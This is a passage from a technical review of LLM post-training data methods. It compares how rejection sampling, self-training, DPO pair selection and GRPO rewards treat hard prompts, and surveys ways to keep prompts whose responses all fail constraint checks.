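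Tong and colleagues also changed ordinary rejection sampling so that every problem had at least one solution, which made little difference on MATH. Guaranteeing one solution helped much more for easy problems, raising GSM8K scores by about 8 points under Prop2Diff when the dataset was small. Prompt yield may therefore be too generous for hard prompts, because it counts a prompt as saved once it has a single usable example.

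### Repeated rounds of self-training

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied repeated training on a model's own filtered solutions, using Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The first round was SFT on the dataset's solutions. In each later round, the latest model wrote several solutions per problem, the filter kept the correct ones, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on them.

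On GSM8K, most of the improvement came early, and progress stopped after the third round. With only one or two solutions per problem, every model except DeepSeek-Math-7B ended up worse than after the first round. The researchers then added the dataset's own solution wherever the model had failed to find one, which improved results for every model and number of samples they tried.

The problems that a model rarely solves form the tail of the distribution, and each round of filtering leaves fewer of them. This is called tail narrowing. On MATH, the self-generated data contained a smaller share of difficult problems than the original data, and its solutions tended to be shorter.

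A short calculation shows why hard problems lose influence. When a model trains on its own passing responses to a prompt, the first steps raise $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of passing. If the filter keeps every passing response, the number of examples is also proportional to $p$. Suppose that $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a score that training can raise. The prompt's pull on $z$ is then proportional to

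$$p \cdot \frac{d \log p}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

The pull is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a prompt that passes half the time and about 0.05 for one that passes 5% of the time. With equal numbers of examples per prompt, it becomes $1-p$, or 0.95 for the harder prompt. Under Prop2Diff it is $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.90 for that prompt but only 0.01 for one that passes 90% of the time. Such a weak pull from easy prompts would fit the small losses on GSM8K, although the models in that experiment trained on another model's solutions.

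Ding and colleagues also ran four rounds on three mathematics datasets to test how much extra sampling helped. They took up to 64 or 128 further samples for each problem that the model solved less than half the time. The table gives average accuracy on the three datasets, with the prompt yield (the share of problems solved during sampling) in brackets.

| Model | First round only | 8 samples per problem | Up to 64 more | Up to 128 more |
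|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.00 | 21.53 (52.6%) | 23.73 (77.1%) | 23.84 (80.7%) |
| Llama3-8B | 37.27 | 36.87 (68.6%) | 38.16 (86.4%) | 37.55 (88.7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.27 | 25.22 (61.9%) | 28.23 (82.5%) | 28.32 (85.1%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 50.01 | 52.22 (79.8%) | 53.95 (91.5%) | 52.43 (92.2%) |

Drawing up to 64 extra samples improved both yield and accuracy for every model. Raising the limit to 128 increased the yield slightly more but lowered the accuracy of two models, so a higher yield doesn't guarantee a better model. Mistral-7B only got back to where it had been after the first round.

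The training sets here differed in size. Extra sampling adds examples as well as changing the mix, and the dataset's own solutions may help because they differ in style from the model's. Tong and colleagues avoided the difference in size, so their comparison is stronger evidence that hard problems matter in SFT.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that reason about images. Self-training with eight samples per problem raised the average score of Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct by 10.13 points, but taking more samples didn't help further. Rebalancing the data between problems the model often solved and ones it rarely solved did improve the results.

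Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built on *DART-Math* in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, but their results were weaker. They made 2 attempts at each problem, then 10 at those still unsolved, then 100 at the rest, and added the solutions to other training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's score rose from 75.4 to 76.0 on MATH500 and from 62.9 to 64.4 on a set of Chinese exam questions, but fell from 16.7 to 13.3 on the competition problems of AIME24. They did not compare these results with training on the same amount of ordinary rejection-sampled data, so the gains can't be attributed to the harder problems.

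### Four constraints against six

An experiment on prompts with constraints points in the other direction. Besides varying the responses in their DPO pairs, Kim and colleagues varied the number of constraints per training prompt, while keeping the amount of data and the gap between the responses the same. These are the percentages of test responses that met every constraint, for pairs of independently sampled responses:

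| Constraints per training prompt | Met by chosen and rejected response | IFEval | New four-constraint prompts | New six-constraint prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 0 | 79.70 | 38.41 | 14.27 |
| 5 | 4 and 1 | 79.51 | 38.66 | 14.70 |
| 6 | 5 and 2 | 77.83 | 36.42 | 12.28 |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 79.36 | 39.22 | 14.78 |
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 78.58 | 37.70 | 13.61 |
| 6 | 5 and 3 | 76.73 | 36.16 | 12.87 |

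Training on prompts with four constraints worked better than training on prompts with six, even when the test prompts had six, with scores of 14.27 against 12.28 in the first comparison. Five constraints did about as well as four when the gap was three. The result was less consistent for pairs with a shared opening, where six constraints scored 14.45 and four scored 14.40 on the six-constraint test with a gap of three, effectively a tie. Over both kinds of pair and all four test sets, four constraints did better than six in 14 of 16 comparisons.

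Kim and colleagues suggest that very difficult prompts overwhelm the model. Another possible reason is that the same gap is a smaller share of the total when a prompt has more constraints. With four constraints, a gap of three separates a response that meets 75% of them from one that meets none. With six, it separates 83% from 33%. Since wider gaps generally made better training data in their other experiments, the six-constraint pairs may have been at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to prompt difficulty.

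The experiment also differs from filtering because Kim and colleagues in effect replaced hard prompts with the same number of easier ones, whereas filtering out hard prompts usually leaves a developer with less data. They also didn't test a mixture of four- and six-constraint prompts, which a better filter would preserve.

### DPO on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems

In mathematics too, DPO seems to work best on problems of medium difficulty. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (*HS-STaR*, 2025) sampled 100 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and sorted the problems into three groups: those the model solved more than 87.5% of the time, those it solved less than 12.5% of the time, and those in between. They then trained the model with DPO on each group separately, with eight sampled responses per problem.

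Training on only the easiest or only the hardest problems gave clearly worse results than training on the full set. Training on only the middle group scored 0.2 points higher than the full set, so removing the hardest problems along with the easiest did no visible harm. Using the whole sampling budget on the middle group gave the best result, an average of 38.3%.

Part of the middle group's advantage must come from having more pairs. Xiong and colleagues could make only as many pairs per problem as there were correct or incorrect responses, whichever was fewer. With eight responses, a problem the model solves half the time yields 2.9 pairs on average, while one it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. Training on the hard problems may therefore have worked badly because they produced so little data, and the experiment doesn't show that a pair from a hard problem is worse than one from a medium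 problem.

### Difficult preference pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of preference pairs instead of prompts. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and calculated its loss on each pair in the other half:

$$\text{difficulty}(x, y_c, y_r) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\hat{s}(y_c) - \hat{s}(y_r)\,]\big)$$

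Here $\hat{s}$ is each response's shift from training, measured in a model that never trained on that pair. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the results. A loss above $\log 2$, about 0.69, means the model shifted more towards the rejected response than the chosen one. A difficult pair is thus one whose label is hard to predict from the other pairs.

The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets and found that the difficult pairs lowered performance. Their method, Selective DPO, drops these pairs and trains on the rest from easy to difficult. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, it kept the easiest half. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Adjusted for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 percentage points. Shuffling the easy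 pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving the difficult ones out.

Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. Among the Qwen2.5 models trained on the smaller dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model performed best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, while the 14-billion-parameter model performed best with the easiest 81%.

Wrong labels are probably not the main problem with the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of the pairs, and performance still dropped. This makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but a sizeable minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, swapping all of them would leave 70% wrong. Better evidence is that correcting individual labels with a reward model brought only small gains.

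Later work has not reproduced the gains reliably. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Selective DPO with ordinary DPO in several settings. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.77% to 30.43%, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.37% to 8.85%. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, the length-adjusted rate was 3.25% with Selective DPO and 19.53% with ordinary DPO.

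Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, even got better results from the difficult pairs. They used an existing DPO-trained model to calculate the difference between the two responses' shifts, then kept the 10% of pairs where it was smallest. Gao and colleagues' loss rises as this difference falls, so the two methods rank pairs on nearly the same scale but keep pairs from opposite ends. On four datasets, training on the difficult 10% gave a length-adjusted win rate 0.9 to 1.3 points above training on a random 10%, and 1.3 to 3.1 points above a version of Selective DPO limited to the same amount of data.

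The advantage over random selection is small compared with the standard error, which is about 1.4 points for a win rate near 18% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, but it appeared on all four datasets. The 10% limit may also explain some of the conflict, because Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones and hurts performance. The easiest tenth of a dataset could well be worse than the hardest tenth, even if the easiest half is better than the whole.

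### Hard prompts in SFT and in DPO

The two groups of studies differ most clearly in training method. The experiments that favour hard problems use SFT, and most of those that favour dropping difficult data use DPO.

Pang and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the pairs with larger differences. They then either stopped, continued DPO on the remaining difficult pairs (about 7,400), or switched to SFT on the chosen responses from those pairs. Further DPO hurt performance, while SFT raised the length-adjusted win rate above the level reached by stopping.

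The benefit did not extend to Arena-Hard, where the model that finished training with SFT scored 16.6, below the 20.4 from ordinary DPO. When Pang and colleagues moved the cutoff so that about half of the dataset went to SFT, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 3.80%, almost where it had been before preference training.

The difference may come from the two losses. In SFT, a correct solution to a hard problem is useful to imitate regardless of what the failed attempts look like. DPO depends on the contrast between two responses, and responses of nearly equal quality differ mostly in ways unrelated to quality. Applying this explanation to hard prompts is an inference, because Pang and colleagues studied difficult pairs rather than hard prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained models on the same problems with SFT and with DPO, but they separated easy problems from hard ones only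 for DPO.

A hard prompt does not necessarily produce a difficult pair. If a prompt has eight constraints, and one candidate meets all of them while another meets two, the prompt is hard but the pair is easy to rank. An easy prompt can also produce a difficult pair, such as two equally good answers to a simple factual question. A filter under the all-pass rule loses hard prompts, and the pairs it does get from them tend to have wide gaps between the two responses. The Selective DPO results on difficult pairs are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the loss of hard prompts.

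Difficulty also depends on which model is training, so a fixed set of prompts can be too hard for one model and of little further use to another. The gains in *DART-Math* shrank for stronger models. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can use more difficult data, because the problems in MATH were no longer especially hard for DeepSeekMath-7B. That model passed 50% on the benchmark after a few thousand examples and gained only about 3 points from nearly a million. Tong and colleagues suggest that such a model needs new problems more than it needs new solutions to old ones.

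The source of the solutions also matters. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B learned from solutions by a stronger mathematics model, and the solutions that Ding and colleagues added came from the dataset. In both cases, the hard problems came with solutions the model would rarely have written itself. A model that filters its own responses has no such outside source, so when its response to a hard prompt passes the filter, training on that response may help less. The extra sampling by Ding and colleagues shows that a model's own rare successes can still help, at least in some cases.

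### Do the mathematics results apply to constraints?

Nobody appears to have shown that results from mathematics carry over to instruction following, and there are reasons to expect differences. A mathematics filter compares the final answer with a known one, so an accepted solution is usually right, even if its reasoning isn't always sound. When a language model judges responses, the ones it accepts for hard prompts are more likely to contain violations than the ones it accepts for easy prompts. Giving hard prompts more weight, as Prop2Diff does, would therefore give more weight to the judge's mistakes.

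Prompts that are hard because they combine many constraints may also teach fewer new skills than difficult competition problems, which can require techniques that never come up in easier ones. Kim and colleagues' six-constraint prompts drew on the same 23 constraints as their four-constraint prompts. Without the six-constraint prompts, the model had less practice at combining constraints, but it could still practise each one. This could explain why training on four constraints carried over so well to six.

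The same reasoning suggests that some losses would do more damage. If a model usually fails at exact word counts, a filter removes many of the prompts that contain them, including short prompts with few other constraints. If word counts become rare throughout the training set, the remaining prompts can't make up for the missing practice. Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't cover this case because it changed the number of constraints rather than their types.

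An and colleagues' model improved slightly when they added constraints to its training instructions, which is some evidence that harder instructions help constraint training. This shows that prompts can be too easy, but it doesn't show what happens when a filter removes the hardest ones.

Some developers now deliberately keep prompts that are hard for the model in training but possible for a stronger one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for reinforcement learning, uses 14,000 sets of constraints that code can check. It drops prompts that the model passes in more than 80% of eight attempts and prompts that a teacher model fails four times in a row. The second filter removes prompts that are impossible or badly written, but it also discards many that the teacher could have solved with more attempts. A teacher that passes a prompt one time in ten fails four times in a row about 66% of the time.

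## What can be done with a prompt when no response passes?

Extra sampling and outside solutions can keep hard prompts in the training data, as they did in mathematics. A developer can also rewrite the instruction, repair a response, give the generating model more help, or switch to a training method that rewards partial success. All of these can keep the prompt in use, but some give the model no successful example of the constraint that made the prompt hard.

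### Reverse the failed constraint

A response that breaks a clear constraint satisfies the opposite one. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore reverses the constraints a response breaks, so that the response satisfies the whole instruction. For example, if an instruction asks for fewer than 200 words and the response has 260, a language model changes the instruction to ask for at least 200 and leaves the response unchanged.

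Take two of the street-party invitations from earlier, the friendly 95-word note and the short note without a date. Each meets three of the four constraints, so the all-pass rule rejects both, and a comparison of their totals ends in a tie. Reverse preference optimisation (RPO) gets two preference pairs out of them:

| Rewritten request | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80 words, friendly, with the date, asks for a dish | 95-word note (meets 4) | Undated note (meets 2) |
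| Under 80 words, friendly, without the date, asks for a dish | Undated note (meets 4) | 95-word note (meets 2) |

RPO also changes the DPO loss by subtracting a term from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_c) - s_\theta(y_r)\,] - \gamma g\big)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. A pair with more differences needs a wider margin to reach the same loss.

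Huang and colleagues compared RPO with ordinary DPO on four models, using Multi-IF and SysBench. SysBench tests whether a model keeps following a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) over five turns of conversation.

| Model | SysBench: before | DPO | RPO | Multi-IF: before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.12 | 62.53 | 67.12 | 66.56 | 66.66 | 69.18 |
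| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.87 | 70.64 | 77.83 | 75.57 | 75.92 | 78.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.59 | 59.49 | 63.06 | 63.20 | 63.11 | 66.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.64 | 75.84 | 76.97 | 75.15 | 76.10 | 78.35 |

Without the $\gamma g$ term, the smaller Llama model scored 65.47 and 68.13, so the reversed instructions probably account for about 60% of RPO's advantage over DPO on that model. RPO also produces more pairs from the same responses, but on SysBench it still outperformed DPO when both methods trained on equal numbers of pairs.

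These results show that reversal makes better pairs, but not how much the rescued prompts contribute, because the DPO baseline accepted flawed chosen responses and would have kept many of the same prompts. A rule requiring a flawless chosen response would have lost many prompts. With five responses from the smaller Llama model, Huang and colleagues could form a pair that met this rule for 59% of instructions with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of those with five or more.

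### When the reversed instruction is wrong or strange

Annotators checked 500 of the reversals by hand. They rated 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable, and 8.4% unacceptable. The other 2.4% involved constraints with no opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls." A typical mistake replaced a rule that replies must end with an exclamation mark with a rule that they must end with a period. A reply that ends with a question mark breaks both rules, so it doesn't fully satisfy the new instruction. If errors are independent, a response with three reversed constraints has about a 71% chance of all three being acceptable.

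Even a correct reversal can be an instruction nobody would write, like the request for an invitation without a date. One of Huang and colleagues' examples requires the topic to be vague so that users do not understand the rating criteria. Their prompt for the rewriting model encourages such instructions because it requires constraints that a judge can check. For example, the natural opposite of a ban on mentioning Van Gogh is permission to mention him, but every response would satisfy that, so the prompt asks for "must mention Van Gogh" instead.

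The unnatural instructions did not visibly harm general ability. After RPO, the smaller Llama model's mathematics score rose from 87.49 to 88.10, and its code score barely changed. However, Huang and colleagues didn't compare natural with unnatural reversals, so the unnatural ones could still be weakening the results.

I'd expect a bigger problem with constraints that every response fails.

If none of the notes asks for a dish, RPO rewrites the request to forbid asking for one, and both notes in every pair comply. The pairs then contain no contrast on that constraint and no successful response to the original request. Similarly, if a model almost never hits an exact word count, its word-count prompts stay in the training data, but they now require responses that miss the count.

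### Delete the failed constraint

A simpler rewrite deletes the constraint, as RECAST did before SFT. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses deletion in reinforcement learning. The model writes six responses to each instruction $q$, and the method selects two failed ones to replay. A failed response $y$ earns a reward of 0 under $q$ but 1 under $q'$, a shortened instruction that contains only the constraints $y$ met. Training therefore raises $\pi_\theta(y \mid q')$ and lowers $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$.

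The two instructions differ only in the deleted constraints, so the contrast isolates the ones the response failed. Deletion followed by SFT lacks this signal, because nothing in the data marks the response as a poor answer to the full instruction. Zhang and colleagues report better results than existing methods with less compute. But when every response fails a constraint, their method, like reversal, provides no example that satisfies it.

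Huang and colleagues offer a rough comparison of deletion and reversal. One of their baselines deletes the unmet constraints from the prompts of the best responses and trains with KTO, a loss that uses single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. On SysBench, the smaller Llama model scored 63.26 with this baseline, close to DPO and well below RPO. The baseline and RPO use different losses as well as different prompt rewrites, so deletion may not explain the lower score.

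### Repair the response

Repair keeps the instruction and changes the response. An early example is *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), in which Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 1,467 instructions, most of them with three to five constraints. Verifier programs identified the failed constraints, and GPT-3.5 revised the response to fix them one at a time. The final version became the chosen response and was paired with each earlier version as the rejected one.

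Repair raised the share of responses that met every constraint from 6.4% to 35.0%, which was better than the 21.5% GPT-3.5 achieved when it answered the instructions itself. Still, almost two-thirds of the chosen responses broke at least one constraint. Compliance rose from 11% to 82% for constraints on the response's language, but only from 9% to 25% for combination constraints, such as giving two different answers.

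He and colleagues then tested whether to discard the failed repairs. They trained the Llama model on all the data, on the 515 examples whose repaired response met every constraint, and on 515 random examples. These are the shares of IFEval prompts with every constraint met, up from 29.94% before training:

| Training data | SFT | DPO plus the SFT loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,467 examples | 46.21 | 48.24 |
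| 515 flawless examples | 44.55 | 48.61 |
| 515 random examples | 39.00 | 44.55 |

With training sets of equal size, filtering added about 4 to 6 points. But SFT on all the examples, including the failed repairs, did slightly better than SFT on only the third that were flawless. Although the test used an old model and the same constraint types as the training data, it is one of the few that show both the benefit of cleaner examples and the harm of having fewer.

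Later methods use more elaborate ways to repair failed responses. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise the best of five responses, the share of instructions with a usable flawless response rose from 59% to 81% for instructions with fewer than five constraints, but only from 23% to 28% for those with five or more. *SPaR* uses a tree search in which a refiner model writes and judges several revisions at each level. Three rounds of this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's strict IFEval score from 73.4% after initial SFT to 78.0%. Without the tree search, the final score was 2.0 points lower.

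### Why small edits make clean pairs

The terms for the text before the first edit cancel in the DPO loss, as they do for pairs that share an opening. Unchanged words after the edit have a slightly different context, so their terms cancel only approximately. The remaining difference comes mostly from the edit and its consequences.

*SPaR* tests this with two artificial tasks. In one, the model must write a letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected responses were lower-case strings of the wrong length. When the correct strings were upper case, the model quickly learned to write capitals but counted less accurately than a model trained with correct strings that were also lower case. In the other task, a story must begin and end with given sentences. Training on pairs of different stories made the model worse, while training on pairs that kept the same story improved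 it.

Repair requires many more model calls and gives the judge another chance to make mistakes. On a test set of failed responses, GPT-4o accepted 79.0% of the repairs by the final refiner in *SPaR*, while the refiner itself accepted 90.5%. For repairs by the initial refiner, before the repeated rounds, the final refiner accepted 71.0% and GPT-4o accepted 73.5%. If a model accepts its own repairs too readily, failed repairs will enter the data as chosen responses.

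### Show the model the checklist

Sometimes a model misses a requirement that it could meet if the prompt stated it. *RuACT* (2026) tests this on medical questions, using rubric criteria that none of eight responses from Qwen3-4B had met. New responses met such a criterion 1.13% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 3.38% with generic instructions, and 91.25% when the prompt stated the criterion. Extra sampling helped far less, since 64 more attempts produced a success on only 21% of these criteria.

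A developer could generate responses with the checklist in the prompt, keep those that pass the filter, and train on them with the original prompt. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud et al., 2026) skips the filter and uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student gets only the prompt and writes a response. The teacher, which is frozen, also gets the rubric and calculates a probability for every possible next token at each point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

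This method needs no judge during training. On medical and science questions, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with a judge, which would have needed about a million judge calls for the medical data alone. With a stronger judge, though, reinforcement learning scored higher on science (39.2 against 35.9).

Putting the rubric in the teacher's prompt raised its scores by 43 to 46 points on medical questions and 31 to 35 points on science questions. After training, the student, answering without the rubric, kept only about 20% of that gain in medicine and 11% in science.

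A short calculation suggests why. Let $c$ be the checklist and $\pi_T$ the teacher's distribution over the next token. If training minimises the KL divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the best student for a given prompt and start of a response is

$$\pi^*(\cdot \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \mid x}\big[\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c)\big],$$

the average over all the checklists that could accompany the prompt. *RuACT* uses this divergence, and Rezaei and colleagues use a related one. The student can learn whatever the prompt implies, along with habits that suit most rubrics. For the patient whose foot turns red, it could learn to explain the symptom and add a list of warnings. It couldn't know that this particular rubric demands the heading "What to Expect Next".

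Constraint-following data should have less of this problem because the instruction already states the constraints. The student has the information it needs and only has to use it as reliably as the teacher does. For the same reason, the checklist may give the teacher a smaller advantage. Neither study trained on constraint checklists, so both points are guesses.

Reminding a model of a criterion it missed can also distract it from other requirements. *RuACT* therefore trains on a missed criterion only if a response written with the reminder scores higher overall than every response written without one, and 44.86% of responses with reminders did. It also uses a second method for criteria that every response meets. After training with both methods, the model met 42.86% of 931 initially missed criteria at least once in eight attempts without reminders, compared with 35.02% after ordinary reinforcement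 learning.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes another approach, RuscaRL, which shows the model the rubric while it generates training responses and gradually removes it as training proceeds. In *RuACT*'s comparison using the 4-billion-parameter model, RuscaRL averaged 56.79, barely above the 56.52 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Add constraints round by round

A prompt that is too hard for a model now may be usable after some training. UltraIF applies this idea in three rounds of DPO, each with more constraints than the last. Suppose a model meets each constraint 80% of the time. With four candidates, only 36% of ten-constraint prompts have a passing response. If a round on easier prompts raises the rate to 85%, and the improved model writes the next candidates, that share rises to 58%.

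It is less clear whether the order helps. An and colleagues found that scores rose over the three rounds, but they don't report a run that mixed all the difficulty levels from the start, and the last round also changed the loss.

Starting with prompts that have too few constraints may not work. He and colleagues trained two older models on filtered responses to instructions that mostly had a single constraint. On FollowBench's five-constraint level, the share of responses that met every constraint fell from 19.06% to 16.97% for Vicuna-7B and from 22.07% to 14.83% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. Training on instructions that mostly had more than three constraints gave better average scores, but Vicuna improved at two and three constraints and got worse at four and five. Kim and colleagues' more recent model did carry skills from prompts with four constraints to prompts with six, so the first round may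 need several constraints per prompt.

A curriculum also does not help with a constraint that the model remains unable to meet. If the model's success rate on exact word counts stays near zero, later rounds will drop those prompts just as the first did.

### Reward partial success

Reinforcement learning can use the checklist answers as rewards, without a filter. But an all-or-nothing reward loses the same prompts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\bar{R}$:

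$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of response $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every response fails, every reward and therefore every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes no gradient from the rewards. The advantages are also zero if every response passes, so a group, like a preference pair, is useful only if it contains both a pass and a failure.

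A fractional reward, the share of questions with a yes, can still separate the failures. Consider four party invitations, none of them complete:

| Invitation | Constraints met | All-or-nothing advantage | Fractional advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dish | 3 of 4 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Too long | 3 of 4 | 0 | +0.58 |
| No date | 3 of 4 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Long, stiff notice with only the date | 1 of 4 | 0 | −1.73 |

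The prompt now contributes to training, but a missing date lowers the reward as much as 15 extra words do. Zhang and colleagues warn that total scores like this can steer a model away from a constraint, since the lower-scoring response may be the only one that met it.

Fractional rewards also can't recover a training signal from a constraint that every response fails. The constraint contributes equally to every response's reward, so its contribution disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean, whatever its weight. During medical training in *RuACT*, no response in the group met a given criterion in 25.19% of cases, and every response met it in another 35.69%. Most criteria therefore gave no signal of their own, even though the overall scores often differed.

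### All-or-nothing against fractional rewards

The most direct comparison for instruction following favours the strict reward. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than most in this literature, with three rewards. The hybrid reward is the average of the other two. Scores are the percentage of responses that met every criterion:

| Reward | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Reported average |
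|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The hybrid row contains an error, because its three scores average 52.8, which doesn't match the reported average and would put the hybrid reward below the fractional one. The fractional row is also odd, since its score falls 11 points in one category and rises 13 in another. The all-or-nothing reward has the best average either way, but there is little reason to trust the detailed results.

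The all-or-nothing reward might do better here for two reasons. It measures complete success, which is all the benchmark gives credit for. Maverick also met every criterion in about half of its responses before training, so it probably had many groups with both passes and failures. A weaker model on harder prompts would have far fewer such groups.

*AdvancedIF* also suggests that fractional rewards may let more of the judge's mistakes affect the reward. GRPO can magnify these mistakes. Suppose four responses each meet two of four constraints, and the judge wrongly credits one with a third. The fractional reward gives that response an advantage of 1.73, while the all-or-nothing reward gives all four an advantage of zero.

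*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found the opposite ranking on reasoning tasks. A reward based on separate criteria gave the best results, while a 0-or-1 outcome reward left most groups without a useful signal. The tasks and rewards differ too much to show which ranking holds for constraints, but the two findings are compatible if partial credit matters most when complete success is rare.

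Skipping the uninformative groups may hurt performance less than it seems. *RuACT* includes a version of GRPO that discards groups with identical total rewards. Averaged over two medical benchmarks, that version scored 47.78, against 45.59 for ordinary GRPO and 48.23 for the full method, so it achieved most of the full method's improvement without rescuing those groups.

### What each option needs and risks

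| Option | Needs | Keeps | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the constraint | A model that writes exact opposites | The task, with a wider gap between responses | Wrong or unnatural instructions |
| Delete the constraint | Reliable verdicts on each constraint | The constraints that the response met | Training prompts that become too easy |
| Repair the response | A capable reviser and many extra calls | The full instruction | Failed repairs that the judge accepts |
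| Show the checklist | A model that succeeds with reminders | The full instruction | Neglect of other requirements, or habits that suit only the rubric |
| Add constraints in rounds | Repeated sampling and training | Prompts that come within reach | Judge errors that build up over rounds |
| Reward partial success | Reinforcement learning with a judge or verifier programs | Prompts whose responses differ in score | Trading one constraint for another |
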